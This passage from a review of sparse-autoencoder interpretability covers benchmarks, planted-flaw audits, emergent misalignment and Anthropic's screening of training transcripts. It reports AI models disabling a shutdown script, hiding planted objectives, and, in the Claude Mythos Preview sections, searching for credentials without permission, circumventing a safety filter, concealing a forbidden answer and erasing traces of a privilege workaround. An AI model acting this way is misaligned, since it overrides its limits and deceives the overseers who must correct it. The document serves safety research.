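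This could explain why the SAE probes worked on familiar prompts but not new ones, although Smith and colleagues did not establish the cause. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may lack some of the necessary latents. An SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real one, in which case a sparse probe could rely on either.

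SAE probes do not necessarily perform worse than simpler methods. Latents cannot contain information that the activation lacks, but they only activate above a threshold, which might make a pattern easier for a linear classifier to use. Using fewer inputs should also reduce overfitting when labels are scarce. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) mentions an apparent exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they still performed worse on English-only data.

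### Steering toward a concept

*AxBench* (2025) compares SAEs with other methods on both detection and steering, using Gemma 2 models. For detection, it has synthetic texts for 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, beat the SAE. For steering, the model receives an ordinary instruction, and each method tries to make the answer include an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

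score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Prompting and fine-tuning both score higher than SAE steering. The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore scores zero if it makes the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

The strongest reply so far comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They point out that *AxBench* relied on latents that already had labels on Neuronpedia and used the same steering strength for all of them. They chose latents for Gemma 2 9B differently:

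1. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users add tags such as "baseball".
2. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. Their score penalizes both false alarms and misses, and adjusts for how common the tag is.
3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs.
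4. They tested strengths from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions and chose one for each pair by cross-validation, so that they did not choose and score a strength on the same answers.

With these changes, SAE steering came close to the *AxBench* reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but it still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also found that latents chosen only for when they fired often had the effect their tag suggested. This is more encouraging than Arad and colleagues' finding that few latents both track the input and drive the output.

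The 50 best pairs involve concepts for which the SAE has an unusually good latent, so the result shows how well SAE steering can work with such a latent but doesn't show how often a developer will find one. The method also needs labelled texts, and a developer with such texts could compute a steering direction without an SAE.

The choice of prompt can affect results as much as the choice of method. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B that improved a film-review score by 37 points with one prompt template and by only 3 with another.

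### Steering toward a language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and the model usually has to answer in a different language from the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance, both expressed as percentages. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

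| Method | Right language | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of mean activations | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English, such as "Respond in German" | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Difference of mean SAE latents | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The winning method averages the model's activations on text in the target language and in the source language, then steers along the difference, Δh. The SAE version does the same with latent values and passes their difference, Δz, through the decoder D. Since each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and the error:

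DΔz = Δh − Δe

Here Δe is the difference between the SAE's average errors in the two languages. The two methods therefore steer in almost the same direction unless Δe is large. Δe could be large if the SAE was trained on little text in one of the languages, which *CLaS-Bench* suggests as a possible reason for the SAE's poor results in languages such as Japanese and Slovak.

Other differences between the two setups could also explain part of the gap. The plain method steered at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25, and public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers. The SAE version worked best at strength 15 in the benchmark's tuning experiments, but the list of final settings gives 5 for both methods. Even if both used 5, the changes might not have been equally large, because the plain method moves the activation by exactly 5, while the size of the SAE's change depends on how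 its decoder directions overlap. Too small a change could explain why the SAE version so often failed to switch languages, but not why its answers were also less relevant.

The benchmark therefore shows that the plain method is a better choice than this SAE setup, but it doesn't show that SAEs caused the whole 42-point difference. The ranking also depends on the model. On Aya Expanse 8B, which had no public SAEs to test, instructions in English scored 90.2 and the difference of mean activations scored 83.1.

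SAEs have had more success with the opposite goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe *LangSAE*, a 2026 method by Kim and colleagues that removes language latents from text embeddings so that a search engine can match texts by meaning across languages.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew which concept they wanted. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong kind of job for judging SAEs. (Three of them also wrote the theory of atomic features described earlier.) Their argument has roughly these steps:

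1. In detection and steering, someone names the concept beforehand. In discovery, the concept is the answer.
2. Developers already have good methods for a concept they can name, such as probes and prompts.
3. Those methods are less suited to listing concepts that nobody has named.
4. An SAE produces such a list without labels, and a researcher can search it for concepts that meet some criterion.
5. SAEs can therefore be valuable for discovery even if they lose on known concepts.

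The researchers do not rule out SAEs for known concepts either, and they mention recent positive results. Their argument depends mostly on the third step, because a long list of concepts is an advantage only if simpler methods cannot produce an equally good one.

One proposed use of SAEs is generating hypotheses. Suppose a publisher wants to know which headlines attract readers. A researcher can train an SAE on representations of the headlines, look for latents that predict clicks and turn their labels into hypotheses. To build a probe for "surprise", by contrast, the publisher would first have to suspect that surprise mattered. Latents from one set of headlines had labels such as protests, economic inequality, how-to questions and cats. Some latents are not promising leads, such as one from a set of US Congress speeches that covered people named Katie or Kathryn.

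A language model can also propose concepts from the headlines. A fair test should therefore give it and the SAE the same texts and amount of compute, then count how many hypotheses from each hold on new headlines. Without that comparison, a list of plausible concepts is weak evidence for the third step.

Researchers have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods more closely when looking for unexpected differences between datasets. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team was not sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

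*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar case with a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. One latent distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers then ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most to punctuation. The simpler method could therefore have revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

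In another dataset, people had marked sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent for ungrammatical text often did not match these labels, and many of the sentences where they differed did contain mistakes. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On these mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, though logistic regression had also flagged many of them.

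These cases support a modest version of the discovery argument. SAEs quickly gave the researchers useful leads, but in the two cases where they checked, a linear classifier could have led them to the same problem. But they had looked at the SAE first in both cases, so they knew what they were trying to reproduce. An SAE can also separate several unrelated patterns, whereas a linear classifier combines everything that helps it classify into one direction.

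Discovering something about a dataset is also easier than discovering something about a model. A researcher can check a hypothesis about headlines against the headlines, even if the latent that suggested it plays no part in the model's computation. Smith and colleagues note that an SAE for one model can help clean data for another. But a latent can explain a model's behaviour only if it corresponds to something the model uses.

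Google DeepMind describes a case that meets this requirement better. Researchers studying false answers found latents that fired on people and things the model could recall facts about, and others that fired on those it could not. Steering with these latents could make the model produce a made-up answer or refuse for lack of information. The search for the latents did not use refusals, so their effect on refusals is good evidence that they are not just labels for the text.

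### How Google DeepMind changed course

After the harmful-intent results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of the linear probe's success. Other groups had also found similar weaknesses when using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them, which contributed to the decision. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, without a way to tell how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible.

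In December 2025 the team explained a broader change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safety of future, more capable AI, and no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It recommends that researchers test their progress on a *proxy task*, an objective task on current models that stands in for the eventual goal. One example is finding a goal that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. For researchers who prefer open-ended exploration, the team recommends stopping after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, to look for a task that would show whether their findings are real.

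The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. It did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team saw no need to examine its activations.

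In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Nanda said that SAEs work well for suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known. This is close to Peng, Movva and colleagues' position, but Google DeepMind also thinks the field has invested too heavily in SAEs.

Others object to judging interpretability research mainly by its results on tasks. One reader commented on the post that the most important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that competing methods avoid, so only work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it produces understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) agrees that research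 needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but thinks that both the pragmatic approach and the ambition to understand networks completely miss something.

Google DeepMind accepts part of this criticism. Its researchers disagree about how much basic science to do, but they think some of the field should continue with it. They claim that too few people currently test their ideas on tasks. This dispute matters little to a developer who already knows which fault to look for, because a labelled test set can show whether an SAE does better than a probe.

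## Experiments that plant a flaw and search for it

A developer who does not know which fault to look for has no labelled test set. To test whether latents help in that situation, researchers plant a flaw in a model, usually by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on a small dataset), and an investigator then searches for the flaw. The researchers know what they planted, so they can count how often the search succeeds. Papers often call a model with a planted flaw a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study.

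### A profession classifier that relied on gender

*Sparse Feature Circuits* contains an early test of this kind. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses from short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

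On this balanced set, the classifier chose the right profession 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender (professor for a man, nurse for a woman) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses.

The researchers removed the shortcut with a method they call SHIFT:

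1. They estimated how much each latent affected the classifier's loss. They had SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, so switching off each latent in turn would have taken too long. Instead they used the approximation

   effect of ablation ≈ −(latent's value × average slope of the loss)

   where they averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the latent's actual value. They kept the 67 latents with the largest effects.
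2. They read the texts that most activated each of the 67, and looked at which output tokens changed most when they ablated it. They judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women, for example.
3. They ablated those 55.
4. Optionally, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 latents still off.

| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender (50% is ideal) | Right profession in the worst group |
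|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablating and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, the method did almost as well as a classifier that had never had the shortcut, and it needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses. The SAE was essential. The researchers also tried to judge neurons, but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate, the result was much worse than with SAE features.

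Human judgement worked as well as selection using the balanced data. When the researchers used that data to pick the 55 latents that contributed most to the gender shortcut, profession accuracy was again 88.5%. But they had built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem. Although the method does not in principle require this knowledge, the experiment did not test whether someone without it would have made the same choices. A subtler shortcut, such as the length of a biography, might be harder to recognize among 67 latents.

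Later work has repeated the task with other tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAEs with ones specialized for rare concepts and improved profession accuracy by 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different way of choosing latents on three language models. The method did about as well as SHIFT with fewer latents and much less computing time.

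### A blind audit of a hidden objective

Samuel Marks, who co-led *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also led an audit, published in March 2025, in which investigators looked for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. The objective was *reward-model sycophancy*. A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores in training. It makes systematic errors, which a sycophantic model exploits even when users dislike the result. In one fictional example, AI-written recipes include chocolate where it doesn't belong. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective.

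*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched for the objective with a range of auditing tools and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the successes to inspecting active latents. But the SAE was only one of several techniques. Another was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. The results therefore show that an audit can find a concealed objective, but not how much the SAE contributed.

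Measuring the SAE's contribution would take many teams of similar skill, some with the SAE and some without. People who have learned the answer cannot take part again, so this quickly becomes expensive. Researchers have since replaced the teams with language-model agents, which can be restarted without knowledge of the answer as often as needed.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

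*AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some pass off code written to fit the tests as a complete solution. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on synthetic documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which explicitly penalized confessions.

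The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The group ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | The model's continuations of many texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
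| User sampling with generated prompts | Many messages written by the model in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Many answers whose first words another model had chosen | 51.6% |
| None | Only the chat | 35.5% |
| SAE | Labels of the most active latents on 50 fixed prompts | Little better than chat alone |
| Honesty steering | Normal answers beside answers steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

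The three best tools need no access to activations. SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model. The five white-box tools together raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The SAE did help with one model, which was trained on documents and was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. The test is also not fully independent, because the group had tuned the SAE tool's filters on 12 models that included this one.

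In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. The model being investigated wrote code to fit the tests, and one of the active latents was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked whether the model was faking its solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the *tool-to-agent gap*. A more capable investigator might narrow it.

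The SAE tool was also quite limited, because it gave the agent a fixed report on 50 general prompts and did not let it run the SAE on its own conversations. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of legislation, the relevant latents may not fire on any of those prompts. The tool also ranked latents by how active they were, not by how much their activity differed from that in the original Llama. The tool's low ranking therefore applies to this way of using an SAE, and an investigator who can choose the texts might do better.

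Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested an SAE under more favourable conditions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to take medical shortcuts based on a patient's gender, age or race. The resulting models tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, choose aggressive treatment for young patients and give Asian patients low doses. They then relabelled the SAE's latents using clinical texts. The investigator, an agent running on Gemma 4 31B, started with ten answers that showed the bias and could see which latents were active for each.

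How much the tools helped depended on the bias. On models with the race shortcut, SAE latents, honesty steering and a third white-box tool all helped the agent. On models with the age shortcut, steering worsened its average score. Without any of these tools, the agent did best when the model's written reasoning openly mentioned the patient's gender, age or race (a rank correlation of 0.79). This fits Google DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods. Latents are most useful when the reasoning leaves out the real basis for the answer.

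Szablewski and colleagues got little valid signal from SAEs on their own set of planted quirks and left SAEs out of their main comparison. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues report that *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly improved the results of auditing agents either.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

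An investigator who has the model from before the flaw was planted can compare the two versions to find what changed, which is usually easier than searching one model. Researchers call this comparison *model diffing*.

The simplest version uses a shared SAE. The investigator trains an SAE on one of the two models, runs both models on the same texts and calculates for each latent:

change = average value after fine-tuning − average value before

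The latents with the largest changes are candidates for what the model has learned. But if training created a new feature, the shared SAE may have no latent for it.

A crosscoder trained on both models gives each latent two decoder directions:

original activation ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

fine-tuned activation ≈ b′ + z₁d′₁ + z₂d′₂ + …

The values z are the same in both equations. If d₁ has length zero and d′₁ does not, the first latent contributes only to the fine-tuned model, so it looks like something new.

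Shrinkage from the L1 penalty can by itself make a latent seem to belong only to the fine-tuned model when the original model also has the concept. Suppose that a latent has the value 1, that its direction should have length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the original, and that the penalty adds the length of each direction to the loss. For the original model, training the crosscoder then minimizes (0.4 − r)² + r, where r is the length of the direction. The minimum is at r = 0, because shortening the direction reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. The direction for the fine-tuned model shrinks only to ½.

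A second error arises when the crosscoder represents the same concept with different latents in the two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most latents that seemed unique to the chat model were affected by one of these errors. The study recommends BatchTopK crosscoders, which have no L1 penalty. An investigator who finds a "new" latent should still check whether it can help reconstruct the original model's activations.

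### OpenAI's persona latents

The best-known result from this kind of comparison concerns *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

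The OpenAI group wanted to know why such narrow training had such broad effects. It trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data, and then narrowed down the latents:

1. It ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most.
2. It steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 to see which ones made its answers malicious. For the best candidates it adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
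3. It kept the ten latents with the strongest effects and steered the misaligned models away from them.
4. It read the texts that most activated each of the ten.

The latent with the strongest effect fired on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks. The group called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice.

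These results suggest that GPT-4o had learned about many kinds of character from its original training text, and that playing a malicious or sarcastic one was an easy way to produce the bad advice. The character then affected the model's other answers. OpenAI's reasoning models provided some independent support, because their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

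Steering in both directions is good evidence that the latents can affect misalignment, but the group had selected them for this effect on the same prompts. The group found that no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour. For instance, steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate.

The latent may be more useful as a warning. The group mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and fine-tuned a model on each mixture. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona latent was substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment required 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive on other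 tests.

In this case a latent signalled a problem that the usual output test missed. But the researchers had identified the latent from models that were already badly misaligned, and a developer facing a new problem would have no such models. As a partial remedy, the researchers ranked latents by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An inspector reading those 100 labels might have noticed them, but would still have needed to test for the behaviour to find out which latents mattered.

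Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could produce it at will and grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was short and narrow. They thought they had made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods, but did not report a controlled comparison.

Follow-up work broadly supports their explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several represented helpful assistants, and steering showed that they promoted good behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in several models. Most were unrelated to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure. But latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation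 and role-play rose in every model, and those for refusals and empathetic language fell.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) took persona directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning and tested them with interventions and matched random controls. This is stronger evidence that the persona existed before the fine-tuning, because directions taken from an already misaligned model might only describe the result of that fine-tuning.

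### From changed latents to causes

A latent can change a lot between two models without causing the misbehaviour, and a developer may have only one model to inspect. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore look for latents that made a particular answer more likely.

They start with a prompt to which the model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and take one answer of each kind. For each latent, they ask how much less likely the bad answer would be if the activation had only its average amount of that latent's direction. Testing this directly for 2 million latents would require 2 million runs, so they estimate it from the gradient:

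score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many other texts, d is the latent's decoder direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation would affect the loss on the answer. The first factor measures how strongly adding more of the direction would favour the answer, and the second measures how much more of the direction is present than usual. The score is high only if both are large.

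Suppose one direction is 5 units above its average but has no effect on the answer, so g · d = 0. Another is 2 units above its average, with g · d = −0.3. A ranking by activity puts the first direction on top, but its score is 0, while the second direction's score is 0.6. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the scores for the good answer, and average the differences over many pairs. The subtraction removes latents that make any answer to the prompt more likely.

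The researchers tested the method on a model trained to give wrong health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not, using 148 pairs. In each case they took the 100 latents with the highest scores and the 100 whose activity differed most from that of a well-behaved model. They steered with all of them and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by score than of those chosen by activity difference could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers also marked the typical range of effects from random latents for comparison.

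One latent ranked first in both cases. It fired on angry political writing, and the output tokens it promoted included "outrage" and "screaming". Steering a well-behaved model with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable validation by 40. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. It may cause both problems, but extreme rhetoric could also lead a grader to mark many kinds of answer as bad. The two explanations would be easier to separate if Dupre la Tour and Mossing had also suppressed this latent alone on new prompts and measured how much of each model's original misbehaviour disappeared.

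The gradient estimate is also accurate only for small or steady effects, which is why the steering test matters. The formula uses the decoder directions but not the encoder, so the estimate doesn't depend on when the latent fires. A developer could score any other list of directions the same way, so the SAE's contribution here is a large set of labelled candidates.

### Whether planted flaws are realistic

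Flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. The average difference in activations between each pair revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the models read unrelated text. This signal was much stronger than the traces of ordinary chat training. A developer's full training process covers many subjects, so it would probably leave much weaker traces of any one flaw.

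Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so the models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they mixed data for the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, where it made up less than 2.5% of the total.

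With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 10.8% in the realistic versions. When the researchers instead trained a different model on a quirky model's answers, the rate was 16.3%. Diluting the training data with unrelated examples, a common suggestion for making the test harder, had no consistent effect. The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with its original, but the developer of a frontier model may have no suitable original.

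Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, because planting can damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that some published models with planted decision rules could no longer explain their decisions in words, because training had taught them only to answer yes or no. The researchers retrained these models more gently. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates activations directly into likely output words, tended to get better at recovering a model's rule as the model regained more general ability. The relationship varied in their medical models. Those with the race shortcut revealed more when they were more capable, while those with the gender shortcut revealed less when they were better at chatting.

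This weakens an argument in *Pando* (2026), the benchmark those decision rules came from. *Pando* treats planted rules as a favourable case, so a tool that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on real flaws. But if planting has damaged the model, a tool could fail because of the damage and still work on an undamaged model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says, more cautiously, that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

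Two studies used SAEs and found flaws that nobody had planted. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, for accidental patterns. It found that mathematics problems in a particular format made the model add the phrase "I hope it is correct" to its answers. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found latents in Gemma 2 that fired on terms such as "African American" but also on "incarceration". Steering with such a latent made the model write about Black patients and could introduce harmful associations. Ahsan and Wallace had mixed results when they tried to reduce bias by steering. Neither study could measure how many other flaws the SAE missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these models.

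## What model makers have found in their own production models

Model makers don't have a complete list of the flaws in their own models either. But they can read every activation, compare versions from different stages of training, and search records of how a model behaved during training and in everyday use by staff. Anthropic has published the most about using SAEs this way.

Anthropic first did so on a large scale in May 2024, with the production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's index of its interpretability research, reports a large number of interpretable features, some of which "appear to be safety-relevant". The caution is appropriate, because a latent that fires on text about deception does not show that the model deceives anyone. The largest dictionary from this work, mentioned earlier, had 34 million latents, most of them dead. It was mainly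 a catalogue of what the model could represent. Two years later, Anthropic used latents to investigate specific things a model had done.

### Screening training transcripts

The investigation appears in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes when it announces the model. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through a version of the model from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

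Besides the SAE, the team used *emotion vectors* and *persona vectors*, which are directions computed by comparing activations on contrasting texts, such as stories whose characters feel different emotions. They also used an *activation verbalizer*, a language model trained to describe an activation in words.

For the first time at this scale, the team used latents to look for trouble while training was still going on:

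1. It listed worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task).
2. An automated system wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept, and the team used them to find matching latents. It added other latents that it had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
3. From time to time, it sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded the highest value that each latent reached in each one.
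4. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team dropped groups in which the latent had fired for a dull reason, for instance because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
6. People read the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired as the model searched its files for the criteria it would be scored on. It eventually found them. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired as the model got around the limits of its tools during a browser task.

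In a third transcript, a bug in the training setup left the model without a tool to delete files, as its task required, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired as the model considered doing this. The solution was valid, but the team worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral, and that this could spread to other behaviour. Finding faults like this is probably the most practical use of latents in the card, because a developer can fix the training task before it does much harm.

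The second step has a known weakness. Ma and colleagues selected latents for reasoning in a similar way and found that many detected phrases. Anthropic's later steps remove some of these false alarms, but the method produces many by design, because each latent flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. If one transcript in 10,000 contains real cheating and the latent flags every such case, it also flags about 100 transcripts without cheating for each one with it. Anthropic gives examples of what the screening found, but doesn't report how many flags survived the review or how many bad episodes the latents missed.

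The team sometimes corrected training problems it found this way, but never used the latents directly as a training signal. A model that loses reward whenever a deception latent fires might learn to deceive without activating it.

### Latents that fired during disallowed actions

The team also looked closely at transcripts in which early versions of Mythos Preview had overstepped. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which its own staff use.

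In one session, the model told the user that it lacked the credentials to finish a task. The user objected that it had managed the task before. The model then searched for credentials in places it had no permission to look. A latent for security risks and data leaks activated when the search began and grew stronger as it continued. Another, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model proposed the most intrusive step. Latents for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and finding something valuable also activated. The team speculates that the model's drive to do what the user wanted outweighed its assessment of the risk.

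These latents are weak evidence of how the model evaluated its own conduct, because the work was plainly about security and a security latent might fire on the same commands in a textbook. Anthropic says that neither the SAE nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, though both suggested it represented them as unsafe or as crossing a boundary.

In a second session, a separate safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right and immediately planned a way around it. As it wrote the plan, latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. They were therefore doing more than detecting words. But the verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. The team concluded that the latents tracked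 the act of getting around a check, and not a belief that doing so was wrong. (The filter also blocked the second attempt, and the model then wrote a clean script.)

In the two most serious cases, an early version broke a rule and then hid it. In the first, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. The latents changed over the episode.

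| What happened | Latents that fired |
|---|---|
| A search for something else was too broad and returned the answer | None of concern |
| The model noticed that it had the answer | Cheating, having privileged information, a "point of no return" |
| It reasoned that this had been unintentional | Rationalizing theft, "just following orders" |
| It submitted the answer with a deliberately widened margin of error | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

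The model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read its reasoning could have caught the cover-up without an SAE. The latents mainly add evidence about timing. No worrying latents fired during the search, so the team thinks the model came across the answer by accident. That is plausible, but feature absorption could also have kept a "cheating" latent from firing.

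In the other case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a workaround to gain the necessary privileges and designed it to erase itself afterwards. Latents for backdoors and malware fired as the model planned this, and latents for strategic manipulation fired as it cleaned up. A comment in its code gave a harmless, technically plausible reason for the erasure.

The internal evidence matters more in this case because the comment could have satisfied a reviewer, although a careful reader should have been suspicious when the model called its approach "sneaky". The latents leave some doubt about the model's purpose. A malware latent might fire just because code that removes its own traces looks like malware, whatever its author intends. One could test this by giving the model similar code with a clearly authorized purpose and checking whether the same latents fire.

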